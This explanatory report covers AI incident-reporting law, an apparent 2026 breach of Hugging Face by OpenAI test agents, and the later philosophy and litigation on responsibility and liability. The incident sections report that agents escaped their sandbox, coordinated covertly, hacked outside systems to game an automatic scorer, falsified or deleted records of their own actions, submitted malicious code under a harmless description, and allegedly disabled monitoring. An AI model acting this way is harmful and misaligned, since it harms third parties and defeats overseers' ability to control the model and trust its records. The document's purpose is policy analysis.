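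When a company uses a model internally, its own staff usually detect and classify incidents. Most legal duties begin only at the next step, reporting.

### Who must be told, and how soon

The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California and New York require reports of a "critical safety incident", which in California is much narrower than the EU's "serious incident".

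| Rule | What must be reported | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | The same incidents, for companies that signed the Code | The same bodies | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
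| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in danger | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
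| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Article 73 of the AI Act, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, does not apply yet. Companies that signed the Code must also send regular updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's law requires the state's incident reporting form to cover only four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer can choose to send more information later, and the law does not require anyone to find the cause.

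California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports developers send, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the office will publish a yearly report that combines the incidents and leaves out names. That may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but other developers probably won't learn from it how to prevent one.

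California also has no routine way to discover incidents that companies fail to report. The advocacy group ARI points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

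OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes earlier signs of trouble. In May, during training, agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. They also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused the service to fail. The managers who dealt with the failure did not know how significant the messages were, so their staff repaired the service and the company resumed testing.

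On 8 July agents started exchanging messages again. They attacked Hugging Face over the following weekend, until the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents had obtained some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public.

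Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, about eight weeks after its employees had first seen agents misbehaving.

The first announcement was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) described the main model as a pre-release model, then said a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. OpenAI also said that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Between the two statements, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but given no date.

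OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in much of its other work, but not in these tests, where it might have prevented the breach. The company estimates that the version of this monitoring in use in late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though that version may have benefited from hindsight.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers examine the incident. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own report. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

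The investigation covered seven agreed questions. They dealt with which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how well the company investigated and fixed it.

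OpenAI originally invited the researchers for two days. They saw about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning). OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out that this left gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

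To check whether the larger collection was complete, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An outside investigator who accepts the company's first selection cannot make this kind of estimate.

Their main findings were:

- Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
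- About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research prototype. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.
- Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They looked for a way to cheat that would work on all of them.
- Agents tried to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though only in small experiments.

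The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had written in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many agents already had the answers but thought the scorer would reject them for using a forbidden method. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

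Some questions about the model's behaviour remained open. The researchers could not test the research prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own staff could not use it either. The researchers therefore had only records of what the model had already done. Their agreed scope did not include whether it would have gone further in other circumstances.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. It allowed the researchers to publish only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report contained more than a hundred. The researchers said that, except where noted, no redaction removed information important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this affected some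 drafting and redaction decisions.

OpenAI therefore chose who would question it and agreed in advance what they could ask. This was still more than any law required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy organisation Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about the company's organisational failures. The most important of these was probably the decision to restart testing in July without fully understanding what staff had seen in May. The only detailed public account of that decision comes from OpenAI.

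### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

The work contained serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, the analysing agent did not make clear that an agent in the attack had acted deceptively by submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's complaint that such analyses were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

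The researchers checked what they could by hand and noticed no examples of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule it out. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of individual agents' motives, because the researchers could check the counts against samples of the data, while judging motives depended on reading long passages in context.

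Using a different company's model would have avoided part of this problem. Hugging Face tried that during its own investigation, but the commercial models' safety filters blocked it from processing the attack records because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open model on its own computers instead. OpenAI had to switch off similar filters before the outside researchers could do their work.

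### Whether California required a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also write that it triggered no mandatory report, because the law covers only narrowly defined incidents outside an evaluation.

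That explanation is slightly too broad. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

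The law makes an exception for evaluations only when the incident involves deception and the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". If an agent had injured someone during a test, the developer would have had to report it.

The breach falls outside the other three categories. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but no one is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. The legislature chose this narrow wording deliberately. According to the California Assembly analysis of the bill's amendments, legislators limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that they also weakened a provision on hacking.

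The deception category is harder to dismiss. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether its models would falsify their own records, so the exception may not apply. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which may not count as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". It is also unclear whether small experiments show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, though OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which suggests that they might.

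Snow also gave his opinion 16 days before the outside researchers published their evidence of falsified records. His office did not change its position afterwards. It told Mission Local in September that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Other definitions would have included the breach. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an international database, classified it as an incident because it directly harmed an organisation's property. In the EU, the Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, and one of the models in the attack was a public product, so the company arguably had to report the breach to the AI Office within five days.

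A shorter reporting deadline in California would have made no difference, because OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, soon enough to meet even New York's 72-hour rule. But if the law had required OpenAI to report what its internal team saw in late May, the state would have received that report about a month before the attack under a 15-day deadline.

### Similar incidents

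Goyal and colleagues mention that, besides breaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government websites, which the company addressed in a September statement called *How we will do better for Australia*. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

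The public knows about these cases because a company chose to disclose them or somebody else found out. They show that several developers have had trouble containing agents, but not which has had the most trouble, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Support for broader duties grew after the summer. OpenAI itself called for a stronger version of SB 53. US Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, to expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The business group Leadership Now Project called for mandatory reports.

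Critics worry that a broad duty to report incidents would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. This is a serious problem with AI agents, because a company can run tens of thousands of them at once. If OpenAI had filed a report each time an agent sent a forbidden message in July, California would have received tens of thousands of reports from a single test.

A rule based on unauthorised access to someone else's systems would produce far fewer reports. By late July OpenAI's review had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and only a small number of cases in which agents had entered individual accounts on other services. The rule would also be easier to apply than one based on "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a company can establish whether its agent entered another organisation's system without estimating how many deaths a future model might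 cause.

Such a rule would still miss early warnings like the messages in May. California could ask large developers to count these in the summaries of internal risk they already send, usually every three months. That would create less work than a separate report for each event, but the warning might come too late. For example, a summary sent three months after the end of May would have come after the agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

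Incident reports can also contain information that needs to stay secret. An early report might describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed, and a detailed one could reveal how a company trains its models. Officials can keep the first report confidential and publish an account once the flaw is fixed. The outside investigation at OpenAI suggests that this is practical, since the investigators explained the main causes of the attack without publishing the trade secrets that OpenAI wanted to protect.

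### An investigation board

An incident report is of little use unless someone can find out what went wrong. In July METR proposed independent investigations that would trace an agent's misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedy would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind and did not cover the causes in training or the remedy.

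METR's proposal would still need the developer's cooperation. Some people want a public body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents in the United States. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that Congress or the states should require this level of access after sufficiently severe incidents if companies do not offer it.

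The NTSB sets the scope of its own accident investigations. It can compel people to testify and hand over documents, and it publishes its conclusion about the probable cause. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff, but they do not control the final report. The board makes recommendations, which the aviation regulator and the industry may reject, but it cannot fine anyone or write regulations.

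A similar board for AI could have asked who at OpenAI knew about the messages in May and why testing resumed in July. It could have ordered the company to preserve the research prototype and make it available for controlled experiments. It could also have followed the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, where the outside researchers had to stop.

The comparison with aviation is limited because an aircraft accident is usually obvious and investigators can recover the wreckage. An AI incident may leave no visible damage, and the evidence is in the developer's records, which the agent may try to alter. A board would therefore need rules requiring companies to report incidents and preserve their records. Otherwise, it would mostly investigate cases that victims had already discovered.

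The board would also be expensive. If it used computing at the same rate as the work at OpenAI, a 60-day investigation would need about $4 million of computing, before staff costs. Companies of this size could afford that, and a government could charge them for it, as New York will do for its new AI office. Finding enough independent experts may be more difficult, because many of the people who understand these systems work for the developers or hope to be invited back by them.

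A cheaper alternative is already forming in Congress. Lau and colleagues describe a new caucus of House members that plans to respond rapidly to AI failures, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes. The caucus could advise Congress quickly, but it has no power to demand records, so it would depend on what companies were willing to share.

Investigators also need people to speak openly, which they may not do if their words can be used against them. For this reason, US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. AI developers have no comparable protection. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that when California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, the state's Attorney General cited problems that the company itself had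 disclosed. Extending the aviation rule to AI could make employees more candid. The rule should protect only the board's report and not the underlying records, because otherwise a company could keep damaging evidence out of its victims' lawsuits by handing it to the board.

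## Who is responsible and who is liable

Investigators can establish exactly how an AI system caused harm and still disagree about who should answer for it. Someone is morally responsible for a harm if other people can fairly blame them for it or demand an explanation from them. Legal liability allows a court to order a person or company to pay compensation or change its conduct. Some philosophers think AI systems can cause harm for which nobody is morally responsible, and companies may make a similar argument in court.

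### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) begins with how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode. An operating manual divides responsibility for a complicated machine in the same way. It describes how the machine will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on.

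Matthias argued that this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn while in use:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts.
3. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
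4. When such a machine causes harm, there are therefore cases in which nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from its users' movements. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great financial cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible figure, but it could not have predicted this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its design. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines and that it would be unjust to blame people for things they could not control. He concluded that both morality and law would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

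Few AI products in 2026 learn continuously, as the lift does, so Matthias's second step is weak for most of them. His third step is still plausible because, as he also pointed out, people can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing its behaviour. This is true even of a model with frozen weights, and tests of a general-purpose model cover only a small part of what people will ask it to do.

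### Disputes about control and blame

Some philosophers reply that control over a machine does not require control over each of its actions. A commander who can deploy an autonomous weapon or leave it in storage controls whether it endangers anyone, even if she cannot predict which target it will select. Someone who fires into a crowd is likewise responsible for a death even if he kills a person he wasn't aiming at. This reply is most convincing when the danger is obvious from the start, as it is with weapons.

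Others deny that there is any gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is flexible enough to accommodate new technologies. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that no one is to blame for some harms, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the more important question is how much risk a machine may impose on people.

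Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but writes that "we need not be too concerned about them", as quoted by Champagne in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*. In Königs's view, a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, so a careless engineer is still to blame even if the machine was unpredictable.

Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. He also argues that blame deters people from causing harm, and that a gap removes this deterrent. But under Königs's account, a company still has a reason to test its product carefully, because it can escape blame only if it did so. Champagne answers that nothing a truly autonomous robot does can be traced to its manufacturer's carelessness, though he accepts that nobody has yet built such a robot. OpenAI's agents do not fit the description, since they broke into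 Hugging Face while trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that, contrary to Matthias's conclusion, too many people are responsible. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener's explanation is that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. If an autonomous lorry hits someone, its software engineers, testers, interface designers and users may all meet both conditions.

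Kiener's position fits the way many people react to accidents. But the driver can meet this kind of responsibility by explaining what happened, showing that he took care, and perhaps apologising. A victim with hospital bills may need money as well, and Kiener's theory does not determine who should pay.

### Four different gaps

Part of the disagreement arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds, each of which can go missing:

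- **Culpability** is blame for wrongdoing. A self-driving car might cause an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability** is people's duty to explain their reasons to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to explain it to the patient.
- **Public accountability** is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to a public forum. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes.
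- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. A technology manager may sincerely believe that her product's effects on people's privacy or well-being are not her concern.

Matthias wrote mainly about culpability, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think made the problem look newer and more hopeless than it is. Long before machine learning, large bureaucracies could cause harm without anyone being culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are equally critical of the reply that AI is no different from a bridge, which may collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Engineers know which precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but people still disagree about which are reasonable for AI.

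These distinctions also limit what changing the law can do. A rule that makes manufacturers pay for all accidents would compensate the victims of the self-driving car, but it would not help the doctor explain the diagnosis. The manager might treat the payments as an ordinary business cost.

### Responsibility for the decision to release

Matthias allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly warning buyers about its dangers. He called this a different point, but it may be the most important one for general-purpose models. A developer that releases a model without a defined scope knows that people will ask it to do things nobody has tested. It can foresee that failures will happen, and often what kind, even though it cannot foresee each one.

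Suppose two developers take equal care and release equally risky models, but only one of the models gives someone fatal advice. Blaming that model's developer more seems unfair, since both took the same risk. Most people would still expect that developer to explain itself to the victim's family and compensate them. The decision to release therefore seems enough to make a developer answerable for the harm. Whether the developer is also culpable depends on whether the risk was reasonable at the time.

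A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and alter it after sale. This gives the company much more control over what happens later than a knife manufacturer has, so holding the company responsible does not imply that the manufacturer is answerable for every stabbing. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download gives up most of that control, and its responsibility depends more on the decision to publish them.

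People can also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever a military robot does. A chief executive could make the same promise about an AI agent, but it would mean little without a real penalty, such as losing the job.

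OpenAI never released the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's decisions about testing are the ones that matter in that case.

### Many contributors and the nearest operator

Philosophers and political scientists use the phrase "the problem of many hands" for harms that result from many people's small contributions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car crash that could involve many parties, each of which may have a good excuse: the driver, the car manufacturer, two software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

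Knowledge of a problem and the authority to act on it can also be split between people within one company. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026, perhaps nobody there both knew about the agents' earlier misbehaviour and had the authority to stop the work.

When this many parties share responsibility, people may blame whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In two of her cases, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, much of the criticism fell on the plant's operators and the plane's pilots.

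In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. It was not unreasonable to blame the driver, because she did fail at her job. But Uber had designed that job, which was to watch a machine that rarely required intervention, and people are known to do this badly.

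Requirements for human oversight could create more jobs like hers. If a company asks one employee to approve hundreds of AI decisions a day, that person will have little real control and may still take the blame for a mistake.

### Negligence

Courts have several ways to divide responsibility between companies and individuals. Suppose an online pharmacy in California builds a chatbot on a developer's general-purpose model. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the chatbot used to warn customers about this. After the developer updates the model, the chatbot tells him the combination is safe. He takes both drugs and spends a week in hospital.

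To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that the defendant owed him a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take such care, and that this failure caused his injury. His case against the pharmacy is fairly strong because it sells medicines and could have referred such questions to a pharmacist or retested the chatbot after the update.

The claim against the developer is harder. The customer must persuade the court that the developer should have expected people to use its model for medical questions, and that a careful company would have found the fault before releasing the update. The developer may reply that its terms of service forbid medical use. The customer may also be partly to blame if, for example, he ignored a notice to check with a pharmacist.

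Suppose the jury puts his losses at $100,000, made up of $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $40,000 for pain. It assigns 50 percent of the fault to the pharmacy, 30 percent to the developer and 20 percent to the customer. He can then recover $80,000. If the pharmacy has gone bankrupt, California law makes the developer pay all of the remaining $48,000 for bills and wages, but only its own 30 percent share of the amount for pain:

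$48,000 + 0.3 × $40,000 = $60,000

The court can therefore compensate most of the loss without holding one party solely responsible, which makes the problem of many hands easier to handle in law than in moral philosophy. But the jury needs evidence of what each party did. The developer holds the records of how it tested the update, and the customer may have to spend far more than $60,000 on lawyers and experts to obtain and understand them.

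### Product liability for systems that change

Under product liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. US courts have not settled whether this applies to AI, and they have often refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopaedia to decide what was safe to eat. The pharmacy's developer could argue that a wrong answer from a chatbot is like a wrong statement in a book.

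In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to bring product liability claims against Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The claims could cover defects in the app's design, but not the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is difficult to apply to a language model, because the model's design determines what it says. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the distinction.

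The European Union has settled the question by legislation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Products sold earlier remain under a directive from 1985. The new one makes several changes that affect AI:

- Software counts as a product, except for free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.
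- In deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after sale from a software update, or from the lack of one needed for safety, while the product is under its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

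If the pharmacy and its customer were in the EU, the customer could claim against the pharmacy as the manufacturer of the chatbot and against the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. He would not have to prove that either was careless. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that the model gave the right answer when it first went on sale, because the developer's own update introduced the fault. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that argument would be weak here because anyone could have found the fault by asking the chatbot a common question about two common drugs.

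The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Matthias concluded nearly the opposite. He thought that unpredictable learning weakened the case for holding the manufacturer responsible, whereas the EU treats such learning as part of what the manufacturer chose to sell.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can itself become a manufacturer under the directive, according to Hacker and Holweg. They want the test to match the AI Act's test for who becomes a new provider, so that a company would not be a provider under one law and only a user under the other. They also argue that the original developer should generally not be liable for a risk that comes only from how a customer applied its model, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. In the pharmacy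 case, this would protect the developer if the pharmacy had given the chatbot an outdated list of drug interactions.

Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. They cannot claim for financial loss alone, so Matthias's executive would receive nothing for his missed meeting. Companies cannot claim at all, so the directive would not help a business in Hugging Face's position.

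The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of biased hiring software must therefore rely mostly on national law, and may have to prove how the software reached its result.

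### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to both the pharmacy and the developer.

AB 316 does not make either defendant liable. The customer still has to prove his case, and the defendants can still argue that they did not cause the injury, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. A developer may not argue that its model made its own decision, but it may still argue that no reasonable company could have expected that decision. The two arguments can sound alike, but the second is more useful to a court because the developer has to discuss what it knew and which tests it ran.

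### People v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over the breach of Hugging Face and other incidents. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 people or organisations that the state may name later. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The first claim in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

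The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal theory about conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The pharmacy's customer could not normally use it, because the wrong answer injured only one person. If the same update had led thousands of pharmacies' chatbots to give dangerous advice, an attorney general might have a case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state considers the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing greater than its social value.

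Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. California's courts accepted a public nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against Johnson & Johnson over the sale of opioids. OpenAI's case differs from both because the known victims are particular organisations and the danger to everyone else comes mostly from possible future attacks. California will probably need to show that such attacks are likely.

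California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The count may include incidents much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but the state has not published a list. California blames OpenAI for the lack of detail, alleging that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

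California also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If this is accurate, it weakens the argument that better monitoring alone would prevent another breach.

Bonta rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Philosophers have made the same argument from choice against Matthias, and the state can also use it to answer the defence that AB 316 leaves open. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot", which could support either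 side. The company may argue that nobody had seen such an attack before, while the state can point to the agents' behaviour in May.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said it had cooperated with the Attorney General and would continue to.

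Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, and California has not explained why it sued only OpenAI. But a common practice can still be unreasonable. In a well-known negligence case from 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugboats carried them. The claims against OpenAI are not for negligence, but a court may be just as unwilling to let an industry set its own standard.

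California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged misconduct, end the nuisance and give up any profits from it. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total could be much larger if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. One million customers would mean penalties of $2.5 billion for each defendant. The orders about testing could matter more than either sum, because they would let a judge enforce safeguards that OpenAI now chooses for itself.

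In August 2026 other states also demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, through a coalition of attorneys general. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* inaccurately described the company as having "released" an experimental model, when the prototype was only in internal testing. The distinction matters in court because product liability usually concerns things a company has supplied to somebody, although California's two claims do not depend on a sale.

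### Lawsuits over chatbots

Most of the other prominent cases concern what chatbots say to vulnerable people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son before he killed himself. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that Adam had broken its terms of use.

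In these cases, unlike the breach of Hugging Face, the harm happens through the user's own actions, and courts have often treated suicide as an independent act for which nobody else is liable. The parents' lawyers have to show that the chatbot's replies contributed to the suicide, perhaps of someone who was already ill. Transcripts can help because they record what the person wrote and how the chatbot answered, although they cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Families rarely have such detailed evidence when they blame a friend or a website.

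In August 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies after reports of sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The following week, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told OpenAI that recent deaths linked to ChatGPT were unacceptable. Both were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, which gave them more influence than a letter alone would have.

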